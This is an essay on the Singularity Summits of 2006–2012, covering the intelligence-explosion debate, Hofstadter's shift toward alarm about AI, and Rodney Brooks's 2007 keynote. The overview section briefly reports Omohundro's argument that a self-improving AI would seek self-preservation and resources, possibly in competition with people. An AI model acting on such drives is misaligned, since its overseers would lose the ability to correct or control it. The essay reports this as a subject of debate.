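# Mainstream Scientists and Skeptics at the Singularity Summits, 2006–2012

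## The Summits and the claims their guests were asked to judge

The Singularity Summit was an annual conference on artificial intelligence and the future of technology. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Californian nonprofit, ran it from 2006 to 2012. Its subject was the singularity, the predicted creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. Believers hold that the future will then change radically or become impossible to foresee. Many of the speakers were believers, but the organizers also invited scientists and writers with established reputations outside the movement. Some of these guests said on stage that the prediction was wrong.

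### The Institute and its conference

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on July 27, 2000. By the time of the first Summit, its declared aim was to ensure that advanced AI would benefit people. In December 2012, Singularity University, a school co-founded by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, announced that it had acquired the Summit. The following month, the Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). These dates come from Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology, which adds that the new owner did not continue the Summit in its original form.

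Accounts of who started the conference differ slightly. MIRI's archive page *Singularity Summit* credits the Institute, Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder who was then becoming the Institute's main donor. Tyler Emerson, the Institute's executive director, said in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (Emerson, 2007) that he had created the Summit because so few scientists knew the issues. A publicist's post in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* says Emerson led the effort with Kurzweil. These accounts are broadly compatible if Emerson did most of the organizing. Kurzweil's website and Thiel's hedge fund co-sponsored the 2006 Summit, which a Stanford University program hosted.

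| Year | Dates | Place | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | May 13 | Stanford Memorial Auditorium | more than 1,800 |
| 2007 | September 8–9 | Palace of Fine Arts, San Francisco | about 600 |
| 2008 | October 25 | Montgomery Theater, San Jose | 500 |
| 2009 | October 3–4 | 92nd Street Y, New York | more than 800 |
| 2010 | August 14–15 | Hyatt Regency, San Francisco | not known (1,100 seats) |
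| 2011 | October 15–16 | 92nd Street Y, New York | not known |
| 2012 | October 13–14 | Nob Hill Masonic Center, San Francisco | more than 800 expected |

The audience figures are rough. The 2006 figure comes from the publicist, who also counted 1,000 people on a waiting list; admission was free that year. In 2007 a ticket cost $50, and the Reason magazine correspondent Ronald Bailey put the crowd at about 600 in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (2007), the fullest press account of that year's event. The Daily Grail's *Singularity Summit 2008* reports that the event sold out at 500, the limit the organizers had set. The 2009 figure is from Forbes (2009). For 2010 the Lifeboat Foundation (2010) gave only the size of the ballroom, and the 2012 figure is a forecast that The Kurzweil Library published in *Singularity Summit 2012* (2012) three months before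 the event. MIRI's statement that the event regularly drew over 800 people is therefore too high for 2007 and 2008.

### Three claims under one name

A guest who agreed to discuss "the singularity" in 2006 had good reason to wonder what the word meant. The printed program, which a blogger quotes in Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?*, called it an "event horizon" beyond which models of the future stop giving reliable answers. But the keynote speaker, Kurzweil, had by his own account been forecasting technology from models for more than 25 years. In the press release that Yudkowsky (2006) passed on to a mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Kurzweil predicted that computers would pass the Turing test (pass for human in conversation) by 2029, and that civilization would be billions of times more intelligent by the 2040s. Such specific forecasts are hard to reconcile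 with the program's claim that models become unreliable beyond the singularity.

Yudkowsky cleared up the confusion in September 2007, in a talk at the second Summit and a short essay. He distinguished three schools of thought and gave each a modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim" (Yudkowsky, 2007).

**Accelerating change** is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that new technology helps produce more technology, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to how much more is coming. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, that forecasters can use to predict when a given technology will arrive. The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds* reported from the 2010 Summit that Kurzweil expects the singularity in about 2045.

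**The event horizon** is the original meaning of "Singularity" and comes from Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science fiction writer who coined the term. The core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and so make the future different in kind, not just more technologically advanced. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future. A person would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move, and by the same reasoning only a superhuman mind could know what a superhuman mind will do.

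**The intelligence explosion** goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in the 1960s and is the version Yudkowsky defends. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop in which smarter designers build still smarter designers. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, which Yudkowsky compared to a nuclear chain reaction.

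The outcome depends heavily on that average, *k*. One initial improvement leads to *k* more, those lead to *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is 0.9, the rounds shrink and the whole series adds up to ten improvements. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred, and the process continues until it meets some physical limit. So a person can accept that the loop exists and still expect nothing dramatic from it.

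Yudkowsky mainly argued that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. Somebody who extends Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip) to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both of the other schools. The event horizon school holds that no such forecast is possible, and the intelligence explosion school holds that progress will outrun the old curve because machines, rather than human brains, will set the pace.

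An objection can therefore defeat one claim and be irrelevant to another. Anne Corwin, who attended in 2007, attacked accelerating change in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* (Corwin 2007). She wrote that it is easy to fit a line through past developments but much harder to extend it forward; nobody surveying life on Earth long before the dinosaurs could have called the brontosaurus inevitable. She slightly misdescribed the school, taking it to say that the future is "linear," but her objection does apply to its strong claim. In the same piece she called the intelligence explosion the most compelling of the three ideas, because software is very powerful for the physical resources it needs. Her views were consistent, since the feedback argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need growth curves. Yudkowsky set out the whole argument without one in a five-minute introduction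 he wrote for another conference. Peter Norvig of Google was also challenging accelerating change when he told the 2007 audience that world economic growth shows no sign of speeding up.

At the same Summit, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who took superhuman machines entirely seriously, argued that a self-improving AI would behave as an extremely rational economic agent. By Bailey's account, Omohundro expected it to have drives toward efficiency, self-preservation, creativity and the acquisition of resources, the last of which could bring it into competition with people. If he is right, people can say quite a lot about minds greater than their own, and the strong form of Vinge's event horizon claim is false. Similarly, a weak chess player cannot foresee Deep Blue's moves but can foresee who will win. Omohundro's argument does not count against the intelligence explosion, because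 he assumes a machine that improves itself.

The economist Robin Hanson challenged only the claim of an intelligence explosion. In late 2008, he and Yudkowsky argued at length in blog posts, which the Institute later published as a book, over whether generally intelligent machines could improve their own abilities very quickly, a leap the book nicknames "foom." Hanson doubted it, but he still expected radical change. At the 2012 Summit, he described a society of emulated minds, meaning human brains copied in enough detail to run on computers. Yudkowsky also came to treat the strength of the feedback as unsettled, and his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* described the returns on reinvested intelligence as an open problem.

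Many critics aimed at Kurzweil, but the people who ran the conference did not necessarily agree with him. A guest who refuted his curves might therefore find that the hosts agreed. Razib Khan, who blogged about genetics, told a newcomer in 2012 to watch the exits when Kurzweil's turn came. In Discover's *Singularity Summit 2012* (2012), he reports that volunteers and VIPs did head for the lobby, partly because they had heard the talk before and partly because Kurzweil's ideas were not universally accepted in the circle around the Institute. Khan could not recall meeting a "100-proof Kurzweilian" there.

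### Who disputed, who developed, who did neither

Guests did not commit themselves to a position by accepting an invitation. The publicity in Laughing Squid's *The Singularity Summit 2010* described the Summit as a venue for any leading thinker, "whether scientist, enthusiast, or skeptic." Some mainstream guests disputed a singularity claim from the stage, and only they are counted as critics here. Others developed the claims by making part of the argument more exact or by offering reasons to believe it. Many did neither and talked about their own work. The titles below come from MIRI's archive.

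| Year | Guest | Talk | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario | disputed |
| 2006 | Sebastian Thrun, roboticist | Toward human-level intelligence in autonomous cars | own work |
| 2007 | Rodney Brooks, roboticist | The Singularity: A Period Not An Event | disputed |
| 2007 | Peter Norvig, Google research director | The history and future of technological change | disputed |
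| 2008 | John Horgan, science journalist | Debate on the Singularity (with Kurzweil) | disputed |
| 2009 | David Chalmers, philosopher | Simulation and the singularity | developed |
| 2009 | Gary Marcus, psychologist | The fallibility and improvability of the human mind | own work |
| 2010 | Terry Sejnowski, neuroscientist | Reverse-engineering brains is within reach | developed |
| 2010 | Dennis Bray, biologist | What cells can do that robots can't | disputed |
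| 2010 | Demis Hassabis, neuroscientist | Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI | own work |
| 2011 | Christof Koch, neuroscientist | The neurobiology and mathematics of consciousness | own work |
| 2011 | Tyler Cowen, economist | The Great Stagnation | disputed |
| 2012 | Daniel Kahneman, psychologist | Q&A | own work |
| 2012 | Steven Pinker, psychologist | A History of Violence | own work |
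| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell, computer scientist | AI and the Barrier of Meaning | disputed |
| 2012 | Peter Norvig | Channeling the Flood of Data | own work |

"AGI" in Hassabis's title stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can handle the range of intellectual tasks people can. Each label applies to a talk rather than a speaker, which is why Norvig has two. Some talks are hard to classify. Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, told the 2008 audience that his company could keep Moore's law going for at least another ten years. He was reporting on his own firm's plans, but Kurzweil's forecasts also needed that progress to continue.

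Thrun's 2006 talk is one of the clearest cases of "own work". He directed Stanford's AI laboratory and had led the team behind Stanley, the driverless car that won the 2005 Grand Challenge, a robot vehicle race with a $2 million prize from the American defense research agency DARPA. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, who was also on the program, described the talk in steve.blog's *Short Attention Span Theater* (2006). Thrun showed videos of Stanley winning, then discussed the next race, the Urban Challenge of November 2007, in which the cars would have to obey California traffic law on city streets. He suggested that Palo Alto residents watch out. The blogger at Science and Reason considered the talk one of the three most valuable of the day, but noted that Thrun said little about the singularity and presented Stanley as an example of what AI could do at the time.

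The organizers' press release listed a question for most speakers. Hofstadter was asked how likely it was that a vast network of superminds would eclipse or absorb humanity within a few decades. Thrun was asked how AI compared with human-level skills in light of the robot race, and he answered that question. Since it can be answered thoroughly without an opinion on the singularity, his appearance is not evidence that a leading roboticist believed in the singularity or rejected it.

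Talks like this were common. On the first day of the 2009 Summit, a blogger for The New Atlantis (2009) complained that many speakers seemed to be reusing lectures from elsewhere, with a remark about the singularity added at each end, and singled out Chalmers as the one who directly addressed whether it would happen. Khan found Pinker's talk on violence only distantly related to the subject. Evidence of what such guests thought about the singularity has to come from other occasions. Hassabis, for instance, gave his 2010 talk on neuroscience and machine learning, but told The Independent that he was not a singularitarian, found the idea "a bit Californian," and thought dangerous machines were very far off.

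### What counts as a change of mind

Several of these people have since said things about AI that sound unlike what they said at the Summit. Calling such a change a conversion requires knowing what the speaker believed before and afterwards, and what the speaker says caused the change. Thrun's talk does not meet the first requirement, because he gave the 2006 audience almost no view of the singularity that he could later reverse. The earlier and later beliefs must also concern the same claim. A skeptic who now expects human-level AI fifty years sooner has changed position on timing, but may think the same as before about an intelligence explosion.

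The cause of a guest's belief is the hardest part to establish because it rests on the guest's own account, and such accounts are often wrong. Without knowing the cause, it is impossible to distinguish a guest persuaded by the Summit from one persuaded years later by watching a new AI system at work.

According to MIRI's own history, Yudkowsky co-founded the Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and by 2003 he had turned most of its research to giving such an AI values that people could live with. He changed direction because he realized that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, a realization he has called his "naturalistic awakening."

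## Douglas Hofstadter, 2006: a skeptic who wanted scientists to take the question seriously

Douglas Hofstadter spoke second at the first Summit, after Kurzweil. He is a professor of cognitive science and comparative literature at Indiana University. His book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) won a Pulitzer Prize and drew many people into AI research.

The book is about how a self can arise from matter. Hofstadter took his model from the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed a statement about numbers that, under a suitable code, is also a statement about its own unprovability. Hofstadter thinks something similar happens in the brain. Its cells have no thoughts, but together they form a model of the world that includes the brain itself, and this self-model is the "I." He calls such a structure a strange loop. Nothing in the theory requires brain tissue, so he always accepted that a machine could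 have a mind, but he thought building one would be extraordinarily hard. In 1979 he guessed that only a generally intelligent program would beat every human at chess.

This made him an unusual skeptic. He regarded the philosophers John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that computers could think, as his opponents. He disagreed with Kurzweil mostly about how long it would take.

### The spiritual robots symposium

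By 2006 Hofstadter had organized two public events on the subject, at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford on April 1, 2000. The Stanford symposium was titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Callison-Burch's announcement, *Spiritual Robots Symposium*, described the topic as whether computers would outstrip people intellectually and spiritually within a few decades. Hofstadter had therefore been thinking about this question for years when the Summit's organizers put nearly the same one to him.

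The panelists included Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec, and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, an attendee's report from The Integrity Papers, puts the crowd at 700 to 800. Hofstadter told the audience that he had stacked the panel. According to Gondwanaland (2000), a blog by another attendee, he had left out anyone who believed that intelligence requires a biological brain. He took it for granted that thinking machines were possible and wanted the panel to discuss what they would mean.

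The panelists disagreed sharply about timing. Kurzweil and Moravec expected human-level machines soon. John Holland, a computer scientist known for his work on evolution in programs, said that people barely understood intelligence and would not get far without better theory. He compared the problem to fusion power, on which governments had spent billions over five decades without success. John Koza, who breeds programs by a kind of natural selection, said that evolving one to do something like one second's worth of brain activity had taken him about 10¹⁵ operations, or months on an ordinary PC. Gondwanaland pointed out that this objection is weaker than it looks, because anyone can copy the program once it exists.

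Holland also found a gap in Kurzweil's case. Kurzweil had said that something like Moore's law applied to software as well as to chips. Holland asked why, and Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools.

Joy was concerned about danger and wanted researchers to give up some technologies altogether. He put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 percent, according to a recollection in Gondwanaland. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, opposed him, with support from Moravec and Kurzweil.

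Hofstadter himself asked, "Who will be 'we' in '93?", leaving the century open. He was asking whether machines, if they succeed humans by 2093 or 2493, will count as "us" the way great-great-grandchildren do. He also showed two cartoons that make fun of people who think the singularity is absurd. In one, a fish ridicules the idea of life out of water while a frog hops ashore saying "ribbit, ribbit." In the other, a scientist ridicules the idea of thought in silicon while a machine of the year 2150 says "robot, robot."

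After the symposium, Hofstadter told The Integrity Papers' reporter that he had heard nothing new but was still hopeful and still searching. His 2005 essay "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity" set out his philosophical reservations. It was one of only a handful of works his former student David Chalmers could name when he surveyed the academic literature on the singularity in 2010.

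### What he told the 2006 audience

The Institute put complete recordings of the 2006 talks online about a year later (Boing Boing, 2007). People who attended Hofstadter's talk or watched the recording wrote down different parts of it.

Just after the event, Jurvetson recalled on steve.blog that Hofstadter had used original cartoons against Kurzweil's prediction of uploading, or moving a human mind into a computer. At least one of the cartoons was probably six years old. A viewer's notes on the recording, posted on the blog Psybertron, have the punning title *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, which sounds a lot like the frog and the machine from 2000. If Hofstadter did show that pair again, he was teasing both Kurzweil and the people who dismissed him.

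According to the Psybertron notes, Hofstadter doubted the short timescales, the promise of immortality, time travel, and the "hockey stick" curves that run flat and then shoot upward. He thought such claims undermined the whole subject's credibility. He also worried that mainstream scientists neither took the core ideas seriously nor offered serious arguments against them.

In msg's *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter* (2008), a Hacker News discussion thread, a commenter who had been in the audience best remembered Hofstadter pointing out that an exponential curve has no "knee," no special point at which it takes off. The commenter thought Hofstadter had demolished Kurzweil's talk with class. Another, who had seen the video, found Hofstadter a bit unfair. The blogger at Science and Reason counted him among the "less hostile" skeptics and thought his best point was that the subject needed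 much more rigorous discussion.

In a 2007 interview with American Scientist, Hofstadter explained why he found it so hard to reach a verdict. He complained that writers on the singularity blended good ideas with rubbish so thoroughly that a reader could hardly separate them. Scientists can ignore nonsense, but if some of the ideas are good, somebody has to sort them from the bad, and he thought hardly anybody was doing that.

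### The premises, tested

Hofstadter never set out his case as a formal argument. Put together from the talk, his writings and the interviews he gave in 2007, it goes roughly like this:

1. A mind is a pattern in matter, so a machine could have one.
2. An exponential curve does not show when this will happen.
3. Minds are so complex that building or copying one will take centuries.
4. Kurzweil's longing to avoid death has distorted his judgment.
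5. Scientists have not refuted the core idea.
6. Scientists should therefore examine it properly, without accepting Kurzweil's dates.

Kurzweil agreed with Hofstadter that minds are patterns. Hofstadter conceded more than he needed to when, sixteen months after the Summit, he told Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder in *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter, following "I am a Strange Loop"* (2008) that a sufficiently detailed copy of a person's pattern is that person, and no "mere simulation." So he could not object that an uploaded copy would be somebody else. He said that a lone uploaded mind would go crazy without a rich world and other minds around it, but he acknowledged that Kurzweil had an answer, since Kurzweil expected virtual worlds full of uploaded people.

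The point about the curve is correct. If a quantity doubles every *d* years, it grows by a factor of 2^(s/d) over any *s* years, so every stretch of the curve has the same shape. The bend people see on a chart depends on the scale of the vertical axis. One Hacker News commenter replied that the knee is where the slope reaches 1, but that point depends on the units. If the doubling time is two years, switching to units a thousand times larger moves this knee by about 20 years.

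Another commenter suggested choosing units that mean something to you, which is close to what Kurzweil thought. He published his nearest answer ten days before the Summit in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006), a reply to Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine, who had also sat on Hofstadter's panel in 2000. Kurzweil agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but noted that when the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it doubled from 10 million to 20 million on the same smooth curve, and the consequences were far greater.

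Kurzweil's forecast depended on a threshold rather than a knee in the curve. He estimated that a computer would need at most 10¹⁶ calculations per second to do what all the regions of a brain do, and his forecast date is when computing power reaches that level. If the estimate were too low by a factor of a thousand, the date would move back by only the time computing power takes to double about ten times. Hofstadter's point is a good objection to the way Kurzweil presented his charts, but it does little to undermine his hardware forecast.

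Kurzweil's case was weaker on software. He argued that researchers would work out the principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years. Faster chips would make this easier, but they do not guarantee that anybody will know what to run on them, as Holland worried in 2000. A simpler objection to the curve is that growth that looks exponential may turn out to be an S-curve that levels off. The blog Documenting the Coming Singularity (2010) includes this objection in its account of Hofstadter's views. Kurzweil accepted that a forecaster has to check for this before extending a trend.

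Hofstadter offered much less support for his own timescale. When Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder asked him when uploading might happen, he said "Centuries, at least," and then that he didn't know. The estimate seems to rest on a view he gave in a 2002 essay on a music-writing program. He could easily imagine thought in silicon, he wrote, but did not expect full human intelligence from anything with a far simpler architecture than the brain. This is a reasonable hunch, but he had no proof of it. It also matters less for uploading than for AI. As Hofstadter noted, Kurzweil's plan was for tiny robots in the bloodstream to record the brain's wiring, so nobody would have to understand the mind to copy it.

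Kurzweil cited the human genome project in reply to people who accepted his general picture but argued for later dates. Halfway through the project's planned fifteen years, he said, researchers had finished 1 percent of the genome, and they finished the rest in the next five. A Daily Kos diarist who attended the Summit reported his remarks, warning that the figures might be slightly off. The arithmetic works, since going from 1 percent to 100 takes fewer than seven doublings. But geneticists knew the genome's length and could measure their progress, and nobody has a comparable measure for understanding the mind. The example shows that slow early progress doesn't rule out a quick finish, which counts against Hofstadter's confidence that AI would take centuries, but it gives no reason to think that AI research had reached the equivalent of 1 percent.

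The remark about death comes from the 2007 interview, where Hofstadter said that Kurzweil was terrified of his own mortality and that this clouded his objectivity. That fear may have biased Kurzweil, which would be a reason to check his work but would not show that it was wrong. The same concern applies to Hofstadter, who wanted long timelines about as much as Kurzweil wanted short ones. He said in the same interview that he would have been "extremely upset" if AI had come anywhere near human intelligence, because he would have feared that human minds were not deep.

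Hofstadter's complaint about scientists holds up best, and Chalmers's short list is good evidence for it. Holland and Koza did raise real objections, but on a panel that Hofstadter had assembled. Hofstadter only wanted competent people to examine the idea, and he did not claim that the lack of a refutation made it true.

### Bill McKibben and the question of whether it would be good

In the American Scientist interview, Hofstadter also complained that everyone in the field wanted to go faster and that nobody seemed to discuss "Is this good?" This was unfair to his own symposium, where Joy had talked about little else, and to the 2006 Summit, where the Daily Kos diarist, an enthusiast, was "stunned" by how many of the speakers feared that Kurzweil's future would end in disaster.

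Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, asked in his talk whether anybody should want the singularity, and left aside whether it could happen. He spoke from Maine through Teleportec, a life-size 3D display according to the press release that Yudkowsky circulated. *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* gives the talk's title as "Being good enough." The title recalls his book *Enough* (2003), in which he argued that people should turn down genetic enhancement and related technologies because these would take away much of what gives a human life its meaning.

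McKibben's objection does not depend on any forecast. It becomes more urgent if Kurzweil's dates are right, and Kurzweil cannot answer it with charts of computing power. But it also gives no reason to expect a later date or a different outcome, because people build plenty of things they would be better off without.

Hofstadter shared much of McKibben's distaste. He told Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder that Kurzweil's vision was "repugnant" and selfish. He said it would be the end of humanity as we know it, and he would not want to be around for it. In 2006 he could hold this view fairly comfortably because he believed he would be dead long before it mattered.

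### Google, GPT-3 and the collapse of a belief

In May 2014 Hofstadter spoke to about twenty AI engineers at Google. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who wrote her doctoral thesis under him and spoke at the 2012 Summit, describes the meeting in her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019). She took most of her quotations from an interview she did with him afterwards, and says they match what he told the engineers.

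Hofstadter told his audience that he was terrified. He admitted that he had been "dead wrong" about chess, since IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of moves, without any general intelligence. Music had shaken him more. He had written in 1979 that a program would have to live and feel before it could compose beautiful music. Later, he played on his piano a mazurka "in the style of Chopin" by EMI, a program written by the composer David Cope. At the Eastman School of Music, he had a pianist play one mazurka by EMI and a little-known one by Chopin, and many of the faculty thought EMI's was Chopin's.

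Hofstadter was afraid that intelligence and creativity would turn out to be easy, a "bag of tricks" that a small chip could perform. Mitchell stresses that this differs from what worries most people who fear AI. Hofstadter still strongly doubted the premise of the singularity. But Google had embraced Kurzweil, and Hofstadter thought that Kurzweil's side might be wrong about the timescale but right about the rest. His audience was mostly puzzled. Several of the engineers expected human-level AI within thirty years and did not find this frightening.

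In public he continued to criticize the AI systems of the time. In June 2022 The Economist published his article *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. He called the achievements of neural networks astonishing, including the fluent prose of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model. But when he gave GPT-3 nonsensical questions, it answered as if they made sense, and he concluded that it was clueless.

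A LessWrong post, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, disputed the test, arguing that GPT-3 imitates many kinds of writer and will reject a silly question if told in the prompt that it may. This is a fair criticism of the word "clueless," because a system that can sort sense from nonsense on request must have some way of telling them apart. Hofstadter was still right about GPT-3's default behavior, and a person would not have needed to be told.

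A year later, in *Doug Hofstadter*, a June 2023 podcast interview with Amy Jo Kim, he said that some of his core beliefs about the world were collapsing. He had once expected machines to take hundreds of years to get even remotely close to a human mind. Now part of him thought they would eclipse humanity in five years, part thought twenty, and part had no idea. He feared they would become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. He thought about it "practically all the time," and it depressed him.

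He had also revised his view of what the systems were doing. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had argued that symbols have meaning when they reliably track things in the world. Chatbots still talked nonsense at times, and he had seen one "prove" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, although *n* = 1 gives 4. But so much of their output was coherent that he felt obliged to credit them with meaning, and therefore with ideas, thinking and some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said that nobody knew how far down it current systems had gone.

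The design of these models surprised him most. In a language model, signals pass through the layers in one direction, with no loops back, and he would never have expected deep thinking to come from that. This was a serious blow to someone who had spent his career explaining minds as loops. He may have conceded slightly too much, because a language model does have a kind of loop that runs through the text. It writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time and uses its own output as input before producing the next.

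In July 2023, soon after the interview appeared, Hofstadter published an essay in The Atlantic attacking people's trust in GPT-4. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) reports that he went through GPT-4's explanation, written in his voice, of why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and called it "a travesty from top to bottom." He was baffled that intelligent friends let such systems do their thinking, and warned that the nature of truth would suffer if enough people treated these systems as reliable authorities.

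Some readers found it hard to believe that the essay and the interview were by the same man. I think the two are compatible, or at least that most of the tension goes away once the dates are clear. The essay is about how far people should trust GPT-4 as it was then. In the interview he also said that the systems made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, but he was frightened by how fast they were improving.

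Hofstadter was still alarmed in June 2025, when he answered questions by email for *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (Horgan, 2025). The interviewer, John Horgan, had argued against Kurzweil at the 2008 Summit. Horgan asked whether Hofstadter took seriously the possibility of an explosion of intelligence that would change everything. Hofstadter replied that it was "very possible," that he couldn't give a time frame, and that he was very frightened. He compared humanity to a driver who meets thickening fog and pushes harder on the accelerator. Around 1993 he had written an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?" A few years later he changed the year to 2093, and now he wondered whether he should make it 2033.

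### What he says changed his mind

In the interview with Kim, Hofstadter named several causes: Deep Blue's victory, programs that beat the best Go players, better machine translation, and systems that could answer difficult questions in ordinary language and even write poetry. He had thought these abilities were far beyond computers, but computers acquired them at an accelerating pace.

Deep Blue alone had not changed Hofstadter's view of human intelligence. In his 2002 essay, he wrote that people had learned from Deep Blue only that chess was more mechanical than they had realized, and that human intelligence remained as profound as ever. The same can be said about Go, but it is much harder to say about language, where Hofstadter had always looked for the depth of the mind.

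People often misremember why they changed their minds, but earlier evidence supports much of his recollection. Mitchell's interview shows that chess and music programs already troubled him in 2014, years before GPT-3. In 2023 he dated his first doubts to "maybe 20 years ago," which would put them before the Summit. If so, they had little effect on his forecasts at first, since in September 2007 he was still very glad that AI had such a long way to go.

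Hofstadter changed his mind mainly about timing and about how complex a machine has to be before it can think. He already believed in 1979 that machines could have minds, and in 2007 he disliked the prospect as much as he does now. He also went from strongly doubting the singularity in 2014 to calling it "very possible" in 2025.

None of this vindicates Kurzweil's 2006 argument. The systems that alarmed Hofstadter came from training neural networks on huge amounts of text, and their designers did not need to reverse-engineer the brain region by region. Hofstadter does not credit the Summit or Kurzweil's curves with persuading him, but Mitchell has said that his worry began earlier, when he read Kurzweil's books. He organized his symposia because the books bothered him and he wanted somebody to tell him what was wrong with them.

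## Rodney Brooks, 2007: a long period, not a single event

Rodney Brooks gave the opening keynote at the second Summit, on September 8, 2007. He was a professor of robotics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and, according to the podcaster Cameron Reilly, had directed its artificial intelligence laboratory until that June. He had also co-founded iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the PackBot, a military bomb-disposal robot. He is known for robots that respond directly to what their sensors detect, without first building an abstract description of the world.

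Brooks called his talk "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event," a phrase that Peter Norvig has also used. Brooks told his audience that he had never been involved with the Institute, so he had looked up what it meant by "singularity." Hofstadter, by contrast, had been organizing debates about the singularity for years before he spoke at a Summit. In *The Singularity Summit 2007*, Omohundro (2007), another speaker, estimated Brooks's audience at about 1,000, well above Bailey's estimate.

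### Why the world would change first

The blogger goatchurch (2007) published long extracts from the talk in *The Panasonic Professor*. Brooks began with the Parisians who watched the first hot-air balloons in 1783 and tried to imagine an age of flight. As Corwin recalled it, they had no grounds for thinking about aircraft noise or crowded skies. Brooks thought that people discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2007 were in much the same position and probably asking the wrong questions.

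Brooks blamed Hollywood for the common mistake of imagining the future as the present world with a single new thing added, such as a superintelligent machine. He expected the technologies leading up to AGI to change both the world and people before AGI arrives. He described robots that care for people at home, and brain implants developed from the cochlear implants deaf people already use. He said that "we will be long gone, but in a positive way." By the time machines surpass human intelligence, there may be no clear line between them and us. A news story in *I think I saw this movie* (Rants from the Rookery, 2007) quotes him as saying that who is "us" and who is "them" would become "a different sort of question."

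Brooks pointed out that he had said "when" general intelligences arrive, not "if." He therefore accepted the central prediction and disputed only its suddenness, though he allowed that humans might not be smart enough to build such a machine. According to Orban (2007), in *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007*, he joked that somebody on Tau Ceti, a nearby star, might be laughing at us as if we were chipmunks. He also thought AGI would not emerge by accident, any more than someone would accidentally build a 747 in the backyard.

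Although Brooks expected slow change, he said the time had come to decide whether robots should ever choose their own targets, and he suggested adding rules to the Geneva Conventions. An audience member then asked whether it was wise to develop AI for the American military. Brooks replied that scientists had faced that question since Leonardo da Vinci and that it had little to do with AI. goatchurch considered this an evasion by a man whose company sold robots to the army.

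### The exponential curves he used, and later dropped

Brooks did not attack Kurzweil's growth curves in 2007. He offered two of his own, which Lamis (2007), in *[Exclusive] Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*, wrote down the same day. The first was for the storage in a $400 iPod, Apple's music player:

storage = 10 gigabytes × 2^(year − 2003)

This gives about 10,000 gigabytes in 2013, when Brooks expected an iPod to hold the Library of Congress, and 1.3 million in 2020, when he expected it to hold every movie ever made.

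The second curve was for driverless vehicles. In 1978 a robot cart covered 20 meters in six hours, and in 2005 Stanley, the robot car from Thrun's 2006 talk, covered about 200 kilometers in roughly the same time. That is a 10,000-fold increase, or just over thirteen doublings in 27 years, so Brooks was right that the distance had doubled about every two years.

Neither trend could last. If the second had continued until 2025, a driverless car would have covered about 200,000 kilometers in six hours, or five times around the Earth. The iPod trend ended much sooner. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, a September 2017 essay on his blog, Brooks noted that the best iPod on sale had 128 gigabytes, down from 160 ten years earlier. Once a player could hold anyone's whole music collection, customers stopped paying for more. He now used the iPod as a warning against "exponentialism,"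 assuming that a trend will continue because it has been exponential so far.

Since the Summit, Brooks's position has changed most clearly on exponential growth. In 2007 he treated it as a reasonable guide to the future of robotics, but ten years later he thought AI progress had never followed an exponential law. Moore's law worked because engineers could keep halving the size of a component that only had to register yes or no, and he saw no comparable process behind advances in AI.

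### Can a long period end suddenly?

I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion requires only a machine that can design better machines than people can, so it doesn't depend on those curves. *Smarter-than-Human Intelligence & The Singularity Summit*, runamock's Slashdot notice for the Summit, quoted the argument.

Good's argument is compatible with nearly everything Brooks said about the world changing first. Suppose that machine ability doubles every year for thirty years while people do the research. Then machines take over the research, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before: six months, three months, six weeks and so on. All the remaining doublings fit into one more year, unless a physical limit stops them sooner. People would see thirty years of gradual change and then an abrupt final year.

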